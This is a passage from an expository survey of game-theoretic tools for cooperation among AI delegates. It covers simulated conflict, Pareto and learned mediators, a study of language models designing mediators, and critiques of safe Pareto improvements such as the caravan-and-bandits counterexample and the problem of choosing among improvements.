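One application of renegotiation is *simulated conflict*. The parties bargain exactly as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they simulate the war and honour the result. Alternatively, they can hold a lottery that gives each side the disputed territory with the probability that it would have won. DiGiovanni mentions single combat and counting coup (the practice among Native Americans of the Great Plains of winning honour by touching an enemy in battle) as historical precedents, but notes important differences. For instance, a defeated champion's army could still fight after single combat, whereas a program game assumes that commitments hold.

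Suppose a territory is worth 10, each side would lose 4 by fighting a war over it, and A would win with probability 0.7. A real war is worth 0.7 × 10 − 4 = 3 to A and 0.3 × 10 − 4 = −1 to B. A simulated war is worth 7 to A and 3 to B, so each side is better off by 4.

This is much better than what the theorem guarantees. A side that surrenders the whole territory gets 0, so the floor is 0 for each side. The outcome common to both projections gives A the 3 it would have got from a real war and raises B's payoff from −1 to 0. Simulated conflict would give the parties 10 in total instead of 3, but they would first have to agree on the odds, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will.

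It also gives B more than full surrender would. B would rather give up the territory than fight a real war against an opponent who will not compromise, since 0 is better than −1. But if the war is only simulated, B would rather refuse and get 3, which leaves A with 7 instead of 10. A therefore has reason to accept simulated conflict only if it can be confident that B will still surrender whenever B would have surrendered to avoid a real war.

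## The case for a mediator that players may decline

Renegotiation programs have to read each other, and token games require both sides to sign the same agreement beforehand. A *mediator*, which acts under an announced rule for the players who choose it, can take over some of this work. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes mediation as a middle ground between central planning and anarchy, its term for the original game. A central planner would need the power to force the players, would do harm if it misjudged what they wanted, and would concentrate power that an attacker could abuse. A player who doubts a mediator can decline it, but a player who accepts has to trust it to follow its rule.

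### A third party that acts only when asked

*Strong mediated equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009) gives the formal definition. A player *joins* the mediator by sending it a message, which gives the mediator the right to play for that player. The players who join are its members, and the rest are outsiders. The mediator has a plan for every possible group of members, which is a joint and possibly random choice of actions for that group. With two players, it needs three plans: one for each player alone and one for both together. The mediator can toss a single coin for all its members, whereas the players in Tennenholtz's program equilibrium randomise separately.

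Messages to a mediator may carry information, but *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) concentrates on the *minimal* mediator, to which a player can say only "play for me". In a *mediated equilibrium*, every player joins and none could gain by being the only one to stay out. According to Ivanov and colleagues, Monderer and Tennenholtz show that a minimal mediator can produce every mediated equilibrium, and that in symmetric games, which look the same to every player, some mediated equilibrium reaches the greatest possible total payoff.

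The word "strong" in their title refers to the stricter requirement that no group of players can gain by staying out together. Some mediators have information only about who has joined, while others can also observe what the outsiders do and react to it. *Routing Mediators*, by Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, compares mediators with different information and identifies a class that makes fair and efficient outcomes stable even when groups of players can deviate together.

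A third party that only recommends actions is weaker than a mediator that acts for the players. It can draw a combination of actions at random and tell each player only their own part. If nobody gains by disobeying, the result is a *correlated equilibrium*, a concept introduced by the game theorist Robert Aumann. In Chicken, an adviser could toss a coin between (Dare, Swerve) and (Swerve, Dare). A driver told to swerve knows that the other has been told to dare, and so gets 1 by obeying and −9 by disobeying. A driver told to dare gets 5 by obeying and 3 by disobeying. So both obey, and each averages 3. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, advice doesn't help, because defecting is better whatever the other player does. A mediator that acts can help there, because its action for one player can depend on whether the other has joined.

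### Two mediators at work

Take Oesterheld and Conitzer's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and suppose a mediator cooperates for both players if both join, and defects for a lone member. The players then face this game:

| | Cooperate | Defect | Join |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 1, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Join** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |

Joining is always better than cooperating on one's own. It is as good as defecting if the other player stays out, and better if the other player joins. A player therefore never does worse by joining than by staying out, whatever the other does. Both players defecting on their own is still an equilibrium, because joining alone would not change either player's payoff.

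In Chicken, a similar mediator swerves for both drivers if both join, and dares for a lone member:

| | Dare | Swerve | Join |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | −9, −9 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Join** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

If both join, each gets 3. A driver who left to dare would crash, and one who left to swerve would get 1, so this is a mediated equilibrium. But joining is now risky. If one driver joins and the other stays out and dares, the mediator carries out its threat and both get −9, although the one who joined could have had 1 by swerving. A driver who thinks the other will either join or dare does better by joining than by swerving only if the probability that the other joins is above 5/6.

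A milder threat reduces the damage. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that if every player prefers some outcome to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, a mediator can support that outcome by producing it when everyone joins and otherwise playing its members' part in the equilibrium. In Chicken, both drivers prefer (3, 3) to the symmetric equilibrium, which is worth 2⅔ to each. The mediator can therefore swerve for both drivers if both join and, if only one joins, dare for that driver with probability only 1/6. The driver who stays out then gets at most 2⅔, which is still less than the 3 from joining. If the outsider always dares, the lone member averages −⅔ instead of −9, but would still have done better by swerving.

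Other mediators support other divisions of the payoffs. One mediator dares for the row driver and swerves for the column driver when both join, and dares for whichever driver joins alone. If both join, the row driver gets 5 and the column driver gets 1. The column driver can't do better by leaving, since it would get 1 by swerving and −9 by daring. A mirror-image mediator favours the column driver, and lotteries between the two mediators support every division in between. The drivers therefore have to agree on a mediator before one can help them.

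### Starting from the moves that players submit

McAleer and colleagues call a mediator a *Punishing Mediator* if it maximises everyone's total payoff when all players join, and otherwise uses its members to minimise the outsiders' total payoff. They illustrate the drawback with a platform for restaurant bookings. If one customer insists on choosing a restaurant herself, the platform sends all the others to the same place, where most of them can't get a table. In equilibrium everyone joins, so no one is punished. But while players are still learning, they rarely all join at once, and larger groups do so even less often.

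Their alternative, the *Pareto Mediator*, never uses members to punish anyone. It works in four steps:

1. Every player submits an action in the original game and states whether it joins.
2. The mediator calculates what each member would get if everybody played the submitted actions.
3. If at least two players have joined, it looks for new actions for the members that give no member less than this. It treats the outsiders' actions as fixed.
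4. Of the combinations it finds, it plays the one with the highest total payoff for the members.

If *s* is the submitted combination of actions and *s′* the one that the mediator plays, it solves

maximise Σ uᵢ(s′) over the members, subject to uᵢ(s′) ≥ uᵢ(s) for every member *i*.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two members who submit Defect would get 2 each, so the mediator makes both cooperate and they get 3 each. If one submits Cooperate and the other Defect, the mediator changes nothing, because any other outcome would give the defector less than 4. Submitting Defect is therefore the better choice for any member, so both players submit it and end up cooperating.

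The Pareto Mediator also makes it safe to join in Chicken when the other driver refuses to. A cautious driver can submit Swerve and join. If the other driver stays out and dares, the cautious driver swerves and gets 1, the same as without a mediator. McAleer and colleagues prove that in two-player games, joining with a given action is never worse than playing it directly, because the submitted actions stand if the other player stays out, and the mediator may only improve on them if the other player joins. They also prove that any equilibrium in which both players join and nobody randomises has at least as high a total payoff as any equilibrium of the original game in which nobody randomises.

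This is a weaker guarantee than a safe Pareto improvement. Suppose that by default the row driver would dare and the column driver would swerve, for payoffs of 5 and 1. Now both join a Pareto Mediator, which has to replace the crash if both submit Dare. Three outcomes tie for the highest total, 6. Say the mediator chooses (3, 3). The column driver now has no reason to submit Swerve, because submitting Dare gets it 3 instead of 1, and the row driver ends up with 3 instead of 5. The guarantee still holds, since both drivers did better than the −9 that their submitted actions would have brought. But it is relative to the submitted actions, and the prospect of mediation has changed those. An SPI must leave each driver at least as well off as under default play, and here the row driver is worse off by 2.

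Default remapping has the same problem unless the defaults are fixed independently of the agreement. Unlike the instructions in the unarmed Demand Game, a Pareto Mediator does nothing to preserve the fear that makes one side give way.

The row driver can try to protect its 5 by declining the mediator and daring. This works only if the column driver expects it and so has to swerve, because no mediator will prevent the crash. If both drivers try it, they crash. The right to decline lets a player who expects to win keep playing the original game.

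The Pareto Mediator's guarantee also covers only its members. With three or more players, the members may gain in ways that make an outsider worse off, whereas an SPI must not make any principal worse off. A player may also do better by staying out and benefiting from the members' cooperation, so the result that joining never hurts holds only for two players.

### How learning programs responded

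McAleer and colleagues tested both mediators on programs that learn by trial and error. In the simplest tests, payoffs were random numbers between 0 and 1, and the programs mostly repeated the choice that had worked best so far but sometimes tried another. With two players and two actions each, the Punishing Mediator achieved as high a total payoff as the Pareto Mediator. As the number of players or actions grew, the Punishing Mediator fell further behind, and in games with many actions very few players joined it.

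In a matching game, each player points at another, and two players who point at each other both receive a reward. The Pareto Mediator pairs members who would otherwise have no partner, while the Punishing Mediator breaks up pairs of a member and an outsider. The Pareto Mediator did much better, and its lead grew with the number of players because chance matches are less likely in larger groups.

The most informative test used Yelp reviews to simulate customers choosing among 300 restaurants in Massachusetts, each with room for one to ten guests. The mediator estimated each customer's tastes from the reviews. When the estimates were exact, the Pareto Mediator achieved nearly the same total welfare as a central planner who assigned every table. The researchers then gave the customers private tastes that mattered more than anything in the estimates. The planner often sent these customers to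 restaurants they disliked, while the Pareto Mediator achieved a much higher total than the planner and still did better than the original game. Customers could keep their own bookings if the mediator served them badly, which limited the damage from its mistakes.

The last test was Cleanup, a video game in which two players gather apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river. At the start of each round, a player could hand over all its moves for that round to a mediator. Players learned to join the Pareto Mediator every time, and both the average reward and the reward of the worse-off player rose well above the level without a mediator. They never learned to join the Punishing Mediator. When one player tried it, the other usually hadn't joined, and the resulting punishment left both with little reward. However, this test doesn't fully represent the Pareto Mediator, because when both players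 joined, the mediator used a strategy trained in advance to maximise their total reward and didn't check that each player got at least what its own strategy would have earned.

### Training a mediator to keep its members

The Pareto Mediator needs the payoffs as input and has to search through the possible outcomes, which is impractical in long games. Ivanov and colleagues instead train the mediator alongside the players. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to increase a numerical reward. Each player learns only from its own experience and for its own reward, and the players share no information or code. Joining the mediator is one more action that a player can try. The mediator is a separate learner whose reward is the sum of the rewards of the players who join. It learns a different policy for every group of players that might join.

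A mediator trained in this way, which they call *naive*, can fail for two reasons. It may sacrifice one member for the good of the group, so that this member leaves, or it may cooperate so generously that outsiders benefit without joining. Ivanov and colleagues add a constraint against each. If Vᵢ is the total reward that player *i* can expect and C is the group of members, the constraints are:

- for members, average Vᵢ(C) ≥ average Vᵢ(C without *i*)
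- for outsiders, average Vᵢ(C with *i*) ≥ average Vᵢ(C)

The first constraint, *incentive compatibility*, requires that a member expects to do at least as well as it would by leaving. The second, *encouragement*, requires that an outsider could do at least as well by joining. Checking them requires an estimate of how a player would have fared had it made the other choice, so one of the mediator's neural networks estimates the prospects of every player, inside the group or outside it. A mediator can always satisfy both constraints by copying what the players would have done themselves.

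The constraints enter the training as adjustable weights. When the mediator acts for member *i*, it tries to increase

the members' total reward + λᵢ × (reward of *i*) − the sum of μⱼ × (reward of *j*) over the outsiders *j*.

The weight λᵢ rises as long as member *i* would do better outside, and μⱼ rises as long as outsider *j* would do worse by joining. Ivanov and colleagues say that this doesn't punish outsiders and only makes members cooperate less often when somebody is missing. But the formula subtracts the outsiders' rewards, so it differs from a Punishing Mediator mainly in degree, in that the weights grow only until players no longer do better by staying out.

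In a public good game, each of three players has one unit and can keep it or contribute it to a common pot, which is doubled and shared equally. Compared with nobody contributing, each player gains 1 if all three contribute. If only two contribute, they gain ⅓ each and the third player gains 4/3. A naive mediator contributes for its members even when there are only two, so the third player stays out. With two members, the best constrained mediator contributes for them three quarters of the time. This reduces the outsider's average gain to ¾ × 4/3 = 1, the same as they would get by joining. In the experiment, the constrained mediator learned to contribute 77 per cent of the time when it had two members, close to the theoretical 75.

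Ivanov and colleagues put rewards on a scale from 0, the result if everyone defects, to 1, the result of full cooperation:

| Public good game, one round | No mediator | Naive mediator | Constrained mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 players | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| 10 players | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 25 players | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.82 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, even a naive mediator was enough to produce cooperation. Players cooperated less than 1 per cent of the time without it. When it was available, they joined about 96 per cent of the time, and it cooperated in 98 per cent of cases where both had joined. Chicken, however, needs the encouragement constraint even with two players. Ivanov and colleagues argue that outsiders can never exploit a mediator in a two-player game, because a mediator with one member can only serve that member's interests. This is true of the Prisoner's Dilemma but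 not of Chicken, where a naive mediator acting for one driver against a stubborn opponent will learn to swerve. The opponent then gets 5 by staying out instead of 3 by joining.

In another experiment, Ivanov and colleagues added an action to the Prisoner's Dilemma that lets the second player sacrifice its own payoff, which leaves it with 0 and gives the first player 5. Mutual defection pays 1 each and mutual cooperation 2 each, so the sacrifice gives the highest total. The naive mediator chose the sacrifice most of the time, and the second player stopped joining. In theory, the best constrained mediator chooses the sacrifice half the time and mutual cooperation the other half. The second player then averages 1, the same as its default payoff, and the first averages 3.5. The trained mediator chose cooperation 60 per cent of the time and the sacrifice 40 per cent, and both players almost always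 joined. The constraints keep every player willing to join, but a mediator that maximises the total may still give almost all of the gain to one player.

Ivanov and colleagues also varied how long a player hands over its moves to the mediator. In one two-round game, the first player loses 1 in the first round and gains 2 in the second if both players cooperate. When players could join for one round at a time, the first player joined in only 1 per cent of first rounds. When joining committed it to the whole game, it joined 99 per cent of the time, because it gained overall. In a ten-round public good game with three players, the constrained mediator reached 0.48 of full cooperation if players could leave after each round, and 0.99 if they had to join for the whole game. The mediator can achieve more if players give up the right to leave for longer, but each principal then keeps less control.

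They chose these games so that the best joint strategy was obvious and only the players' willingness to join was in doubt. The results are therefore evidence that a mediator can learn to keep its members, but they don't show that it could discover good strategies in a complicated negotiation.

### Language models that design their own mediators

Both of these studies used small programs built for particular games. More recently, Tewolde and colleagues compared mediation with other ways of sustaining cooperation among large language models. They write that they were the first to test mediation with such models. They used six: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, the older GPT-4o, and Qwen3-30B, the cheapest to run. Every combination of models played each game, and the researchers told each model to maximise its own points.

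The models played four games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a Traveller's Dilemma with sums from 2 to 5, a public good game in which three players share a pot multiplied by 1.5, and a trust game. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does.

The models proposed the mediators themselves, each specifying what its mediator should do for each possible number of members. They then voted for as many proposals as they approved of. The proposal with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. Each model then decided whether to join the winning mediator or play for itself.

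The other mechanisms were repetition with the same partner, reputation, and contracts. In the reputation condition, models met changing partners and saw records of their past behaviour, and one version added the records of those partners' earlier partners. Under a contract, players who accepted it paid each other for particular actions. Models proposed contracts and voted on them in the same way as mediators. The figures below are average payoffs, where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates fully:

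| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public good | Traveller's Dilemma | Trust game | All four games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Reputation, longer records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

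Without a mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o almost always defected. Mediation came second overall to contracts, and nearly all of the gap comes from the public good game. In that game, three players have to accept the mediator, and one who declines can spoil the result for the other two. Contracts have the advantage of letting players transfer payoffs to each other, which isn't always possible. A good contract can also make cooperation the best choice regardless of what the others do. In the Traveller's Dilemma and the trust game, no mediator of this kind can make joining the best choice regardless of what the others do.

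Scores varied widely around this average. Under mediation, both versions of Gemini and Claude scored between 0.85 and 0.87, GPT-5.2 scored 0.76, Qwen 0.58 and GPT-4o 0.24. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to join the winning mediator. In some cases GPT-4o identified joining as its best option but still submitted a random mixture of actions, reasoning that it should stay unpredictable.

The models were fairly good at designing mediators. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, 80 to 89 per cent of proposals made it an equilibrium for everyone to join and cooperate. The rate was about 22 per cent lower in the Traveller's Dilemma and the public good game. GPT-4o's proposals often failed in both, as did Qwen's in the Traveller's Dilemma and GPT-5.2's in the public good game. A poor proposal did little harm as long as another model had made a good one and the voters recognised it. In every game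 except the public good game, at least one mediator won unanimous approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time.

Tewolde and colleagues also used the payoffs they had measured to calculate what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned the most. The calculation assumed that each model's own behaviour stayed the same. Under mediation, the average payoff rose from 0.695 to 1.000 as the models that failed to join disappeared. Contracts and repetition reached 0.999 and 0.992, so the differences between the three almost vanished. Without a mechanism, the average fell from 0.072 to 0.021 because the switching eliminated the more cooperative models.

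These games lack the conflict that makes Chicken difficult. In each, the players can readily identify one cooperative outcome that they all prefer to mutual defection, so a model playing for its own points has good reason to approve a mediator that produces it. The researchers also ran the Stag Hunt, which has two equilibria, but both players prefer the same one. In Chicken, each driver would have reason to propose a mediator under which it dares and the other swerves. If each approved only its own proposal, the random tie-break would decide between them. The driver who lost the draw could then join for a payoff of 1, or stay out and dare in the hope that the winner hadn't joined and would swerve.

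## The sceptics' case: the bargaining problem returns

If two drivers each propose the mediator that suits them, they end up arguing over whose mediator to use instead of who swerves. Sceptics expect a similar problem with every scheme described so far. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) leaves the contest between the delegates unchanged, but the principals still choose their delegates, make other commitments and pick one SPI out of several, and they can bargain just as hard over those choices.

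The most serious problem is the choice of delegates. An SPI leaves everyone at least as well off as if the same delegates had played the original game. But if principals send tougher delegates because the SPI has made clashes less damaging, someone may still end up worse off than without it. The researcher Vojtěch Kovařík illustrated this with a story about a caravan.

### The caravan and the bandits

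A merchant's caravan carries goods worth 10. Bandits can ambush it and demand a share, or leave it alone and forage. Each side spends 1 on food, except that foraging bandits spend nothing. If the caravan gives in to an ambush, the commotion ruins goods worth 2 and the two sides split the remaining 8, so each ends up with 3. If it resists, the fight destroys the goods and injures both sides. The merchant's payoffs come first:

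| | Ambush | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Give in** | 3, 3 | 9, 0 |
| **Resist** | −2, −2 | 9, 0 |

In some equilibria, the caravan would resist an ambush at least three times in five and the bandits stay away. But suppose the default is another equilibrium, in which the bandits ambush and the caravan gives in.

By default, the bandits would never come unarmed, because the caravan would ignore them. Under a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), the bandits leave their weapons at home, and the caravan treats an unarmed ambush exactly as it would have treated an armed one. If it would have given in, it still does, and each side gets 4 instead of 3. If it would have resisted, it drives the bandits off and keeps 9, which is more than it would have kept after an armed fight, and the bandits get −1 instead of −2.

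Now go back to the moment when the merchant gives the caravan its orders and the bandit leader decides whether to adopt the SPI. Suppose that the merchant is always willing to sign and the bandits always ambush:

| | Bandits reject the SPI | Bandits adopt the SPI |
|---|---|---|
| **Order to give in** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| **Order to resist** | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

The bandits gain 1 by adopting the SPI, whatever the merchant has ordered. A merchant who expects them to adopt it prefers resistance, which brings 9 instead of 4. So in the only Nash equilibrium, the caravan resists unarmed bandits, whose payoff has fallen from 3 to −1. The caravan has kept its side of the agreement, since it would have resisted an armed ambush too, but the merchant ordered resistance only because the bandits would be unarmed.

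Bandits who foresee this may refuse the SPI. If they can visibly commit to carrying weapons, or if the merchant can predict what they will do, refusing is their best choice, because the merchant will then order surrender and the bandits will keep their 3. Both sides forgo the 4 they could have had.

Most people would be glad to see bandits lose. If the bandits can take up farming for a payoff of 1, they will, and the merchant keeps 9. But the same incentives can drive away people whose work is useful. Suppose that rangers who keep the forest clear of monsters take the bandits' place. If they leave, a caravan that still travels loses 1:

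| | Rangers reject the SPI | Rangers adopt the SPI | Rangers leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Order to give in** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | −1, 1 |
| **Order to resist** | −2, −2 | 9, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Stay at home** | 0, −1 | 0, −1 | 0, 1 |

Without the middle column, the game has an equilibrium in which the rangers demand their share, the merchant gives in, and each gets 3. With the column, the rangers would rather adopt the SPI. The merchant would then order resistance, the rangers would leave, and the merchant would stay at home. This outcome is now the only equilibrium, and it gives the merchant 0 and the rangers 1.

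The Demand Game, in which two countries send commissions to settle who gets a desert, creates a milder version of this incentive. The commissions must treat an unarmed clash as a war, but each country's true payoff from it is 1. A parliament that knows the commissions will play the unarmed game therefore does best to appoint people who always demand. They earn the country 1 instead of 0 if the other side demands, and 2 instead of 1 if it refrains. If both parliaments do this, each country gets 1, which is more than the 0.75 they would average in the original game's symmetric equilibrium. But a country whose commission would have won the desert in the original game gets 1 instead of 2.

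The caravan game turns out worse because the mock fight is so attractive to the merchant. It is worth 9, as much as no ambush, while giving in to armed bandits is worth only 3. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé use low fallbacks to avoid such rewards.

### How demands can rise without anyone intending it

A dishonest principal could tell an AI delegate to make itself more aggressive and erase traces of the change. But demands can also rise without dishonesty. A company might adopt an SPI for all its negotiating agents, notice some years later that its tougher agents get better deals, and start to favour them. It may never realise that these agents do better because the SPI limits the damage from their clashes.

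Selection can have the same effect even if nobody changes a policy. Imagine many merchants and many groups of bandits, each with a fixed policy. They meet in random pairs, and policies that earn more become more common. Bandits who use the SPI always earn 1 more than those who don't, so its use spreads. If a share *s* of the bandits use it, the average payoffs to merchants are:

- giving in: 4*s* + 3(1 − *s*) = 3 + *s*
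- resisting: 9*s* − 2(1 − *s*) = 11*s* − 2

Resisting pays more once *s* exceeds one half. Merchants who resist then become more common, and the bandits' payoffs fall towards −1. In Kovařík's model, where a policy's share grows exponentially with its payoff, the only stable state is the Nash equilibrium of the game between merchant and bandit leader. No individual group of bandits gains by giving up the SPI, because against a resisting caravan it would get −2 instead of −1.

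Lasting relationships can prevent this outcome. If the same merchant and bandits meet repeatedly and care about their average payoffs, the merchant can, in equilibrium, give in to unarmed bandits every time, which gives each side 4. The bandits threaten to bring real weapons if the merchant starts to resist, but they never have to carry out the threat. This works only if the bandits can recognise the merchant and notice a change of policy.

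### Demands that don't depend on the scheme

A merchant could also reassure the bandits by promising both to treat unarmed bandits like armed ones and to resist only as often as it would have if bandits could come only with weapons. The first promise alone isn't enough, because the merchant can keep it by resisting armed and unarmed bandits alike. With both promises, the caravan gives in and both sides get 4, so bandits should accept nothing less. But it is hard to know what the second promise requires. After a generation of unarmed ambushes, even the merchant may no longer know how it would have acted in a world without them.

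DiGiovanni compares the underlying problem to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. Even if an SPI doesn't itself raise anyone's demands, the parties may start from higher demands because they expect it to soften a clash. Their counterparts will then take part only if they have some assurance against this. The agenda contains two candidates for what that assurance should be:

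- *Participation independence*: a party demands as much as it would have if its counterpart had not taken part in the SPI.
- *Foreknowledge independence*: a party demands as much as it would have if it had known, before settling on its demands, that its counterpart would not take part.

Suppose an agent demands 60 per cent of a disputed sum whether or not its counterpart takes part in the SPI. The agent satisfies participation independence. But if it would have demanded only 50 per cent had it known in advance that the counterpart would not take part, it violates foreknowledge independence, because the expectation of an SPI has raised its demand by ten percentage points.

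Let *p* be the program a party starts from before the SPI modifies it. Let *q* be the program the party would have chosen if the others had actually used their unmodified programs, and *r* the one it would have chosen if it had believed they would. Participation independence requires *p* = *q*, and foreknowledge independence requires *p* = *r*. Both also require that the SPI leave the demands in *p* unchanged, which DiGiovanni calls *demand preservation*.

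The caravan game shows why the choice between participation independence and foreknowledge independence matters. Suppose the merchant gives its order without seeing what the bandits have chosen. The order to resist then satisfies participation independence, because it would have been the same if the bandits had come armed. The bandits therefore do no worse by taking part than by refusing, since they get −1 instead of −2. But a merchant who had known that they would come armed would have ordered surrender, so the order violates foreknowledge independence. This violation leaves the bandits worse off than they would have been without the scheme, when they would have got 3.

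Participation independence is enough for a party that only has to decide whether to join. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé rely on it in their theorem, where it holds automatically because the parties choose their programs independently. People who decide whether to make SPIs generally available must instead ask whether the parties will be better off than if SPIs had never existed. The caravan game suggests they need foreknowledge independence, or something close to it.

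DiGiovanni's agenda is more cautious. It treats the definitions as provisional and describes the exact argument for foreknowledge independence as less clear, although some researchers consider the condition important. According to the agenda, one advantage of the condition is that if developers give an AI system an SPI but keep its demands as they would have been without one, the change can't make conflict more likely with systems that refuse to use SPIs.

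Foreknowledge independence is also harder to establish. Reading a public program shows how it responds to a counterpart that refuses the SPI, but not what its principal would have written with different expectations.

### Where the objection applies

The objection is much weaker if the principals have already chosen their delegates when the opportunity for an SPI arises. Kovařík imagines an unexpected fairy who arrives after the delegates have left and offers the principals a contract that replaces some bad outcomes with better ones. The guarantee holds in full because nobody could have prepared for her.

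Oesterheld, who helped develop SPIs, accepts that the parties must not change their other behaviour but considers this more realistic than Kovařík does. For example, two parties might send lawyers to settle a dispute and sign a contract to pay them only according to the payoffs of the substitute game. The lawyers may know that their clients don't mind the mock clash, and a client may even beg its lawyer never to give in, but the lawyer earns more by ignoring the plea. The clients could still cheat by hiring more aggressive lawyers for the occasion, but they have less opportunity to do so if they use their regular lawyers or can't tell which lawyers are aggressive.

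It is harder to keep other behaviour fixed over a long period. DiGiovanni quotes Oesterheld's example of someone who plans to hand his resources to an AI system in 20 years. If he expects to use surrogate goals then, that expectation may influence many of his decisions in the meantime, including how he trains his AI systems.

Kovařík guessed, with about 75 per cent probability, that surrogate goals and SPIs would amount to a formal version of methods people already use, with similar benefits and limits. He didn't expect them to solve every problem with threats, or to be useless. He thought they might work better for AI systems, which could be better than people at making credible commitments and showing each other how they decide.

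This seems about right. The caravan game is a clear counterexample to the claim that an SPI is safe for everyone in every setting. But the objection doesn't refute the theorems, which compare two ways for the same delegates to act. SPIs remain most convincing for isolated disputes between delegates whose principals chose them for other reasons, and least convincing for large populations of delegates that their owners replace according to results, unless something keeps the delegates' demands from gradually rising.

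### Why people seldom sign such agreements

If SPIs worked, one might expect people to use them already. People can make binding contracts and are partly transparent to each other, so they meet the requirements to some extent. Perhaps they do use something similar without thinking about it. Two people who shout at each other instead of hitting each other have replaced a harmful fight with a less harmful one. However, they may only be afraid of the police or of losing friends, so it is hard to tell whether this counts as an example.

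Explicit agreements seem rarer, partly for reasons that don't apply to every dispute. Many of the best cases for an SPI involve blackmail, and people may not want to put in writing that they are party to something illegal. A price war hurts all the companies involved, so they could gain from replacing it with a mock one, but competition law in most countries would forbid the agreement.

Such laws exist for a good reason. An SPI benefits the principals who sign it, but its definition doesn't cover the effects on anyone else. Customers gain from price wars and would pay more under an agreement that ended them. Some threats also benefit society, such as the threat of punishment for tax evasion, and an SPI that made them harmless could do damage. SPIs can still help the parties, but these effects on others are a reason not to welcome every SPI. The same concern applies to other tools that help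 people cooperate, since they could also help firms form cartels.

### Better than the default, but compared with what else?

Even if nobody's demands change, a principal may ask why it should adopt an SPI rather than some third option. Oesterheld raised this question about his own proposal in *A gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

The definition of an SPI compares the new game only with the original. As DiGiovanni restates the problem, the new game is not guaranteed to be better for everyone than every other game the principals could have given their delegates.

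In the Demand Game, Aliceland could bind Alice to make an armed demand and show this commitment to Bobbesia. If Bob is still free to respond, he backs down and Aliceland gets 2. The unarmed game gives Aliceland at most 2, and an average of 1 in the symmetric equilibrium, so the commitment looks better than both the SPI and the default. But Bobbesia can reason the same way. If both countries bind their commissions to make armed demands, they go to war and get −3 each.

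Oesterheld and Conitzer's programs deter this deviation by responding to any other instruction with an armed demand. But the same threat can support other equilibria, including one in which Aliceland always demands and Bobbesia always backs down, for payoffs of 2 and 0. Aliceland has no reason to prefer an SPI to that equilibrium just because the SPI is better than default play.

One way to close the gap is *decision factorisation*, in which a principal decides whether to adopt the SPI before considering any other commitments. If it would make equivalent commitments with or without the SPI, the two futures differ only in how harmful a clash would be, so adopting the SPI is better.

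This works only if adopting the SPI doesn't influence the later decisions. Aliceland's parliament would not meet this condition, because it knows that an unarmed clash is harmless and would therefore bind its commission to make demands. An agent that has adopted a surrogate goal may meet the condition, because the agent now has something to lose. In Baumann's example, if Alice first comes to dread the platinum sphere and only then decides how often to give in to Bob's threats, she has reason to take threats involving the sphere seriously.

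The result changes if Alice reverses the order and decides how to respond to threats against the sphere while she still doesn't care about it. She would lose 10 by giving in and nothing by refusing, so she commits to refusing every time. Bob then loses 5 whenever he carries out such a threat, so he does better to threaten her life, as before. According to DiGiovanni, Oesterheld therefore considers it important to adopt surrogate goals before deciding whether to make other commitments. If developers fixed an AI system's bargaining policy before adding a surrogate goal, the goal might not work.

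Another answer is to look for a change that improves on *any* strategies the principals might have chosen, without treating one of them as the default. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé try to do this with renegotiation programs, which can contain any conditional commitment. If Aliceland prefers to commit to an armed demand, it can put that commitment inside a renegotiation program. If Bobbesia backs down, Aliceland still gets 2. If Bobbesia has made the same commitment in a program with the same fallback, the two countries can replace the war with the unarmed clash and get 1 each instead of −3. So if a sceptic proposes a strategy as a better alternative to the SPI, the principals can apply the SPI to that strategy too.

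This answer removes the need for a privileged default, but it doesn't settle which strategy to start from, because it compares each strategy only with a renegotiating version of itself. If Aliceland knows that renegotiation will save it from war, it has more reason to start from an aggressive strategy. The parties therefore still need something like foreknowledge independence. DiGiovanni also treats it as a separate question whether each principal, before knowing what the others will do, would choose a change that benefits everyone afterwards.

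The gap is a flaw in one argument for SPIs, but it doesn't show that adopting one would be a mistake. Proof that an SPI beats default play is sufficient reason to adopt it only for principals who would otherwise accept default play.

### Which improvement to choose

Principals who want to adopt an SPI still have to agree on which one, and this is the SPI selection problem. It does not show up in the Demand Game as long as the commissions must use the original actions. With Oesterheld and Conitzer's version of token games, the countries could replace war with any peaceful settlement, provided that the commissions still treated a clash as a war, so they would have to agree on which one.

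Suppose the countries expect the symmetric equilibrium, in which a clash occurs one time in 16. Their average payoffs depend on the settlement as follows:

| What happens after a clash | Aliceland | Bobbesia |
|---|---|---|
| War (default) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Aliceland gets the desert | 1.0625 | 0.9375 |
| Each country gets 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bobbesia gets the desert | 0.9375 | 1.0625 |

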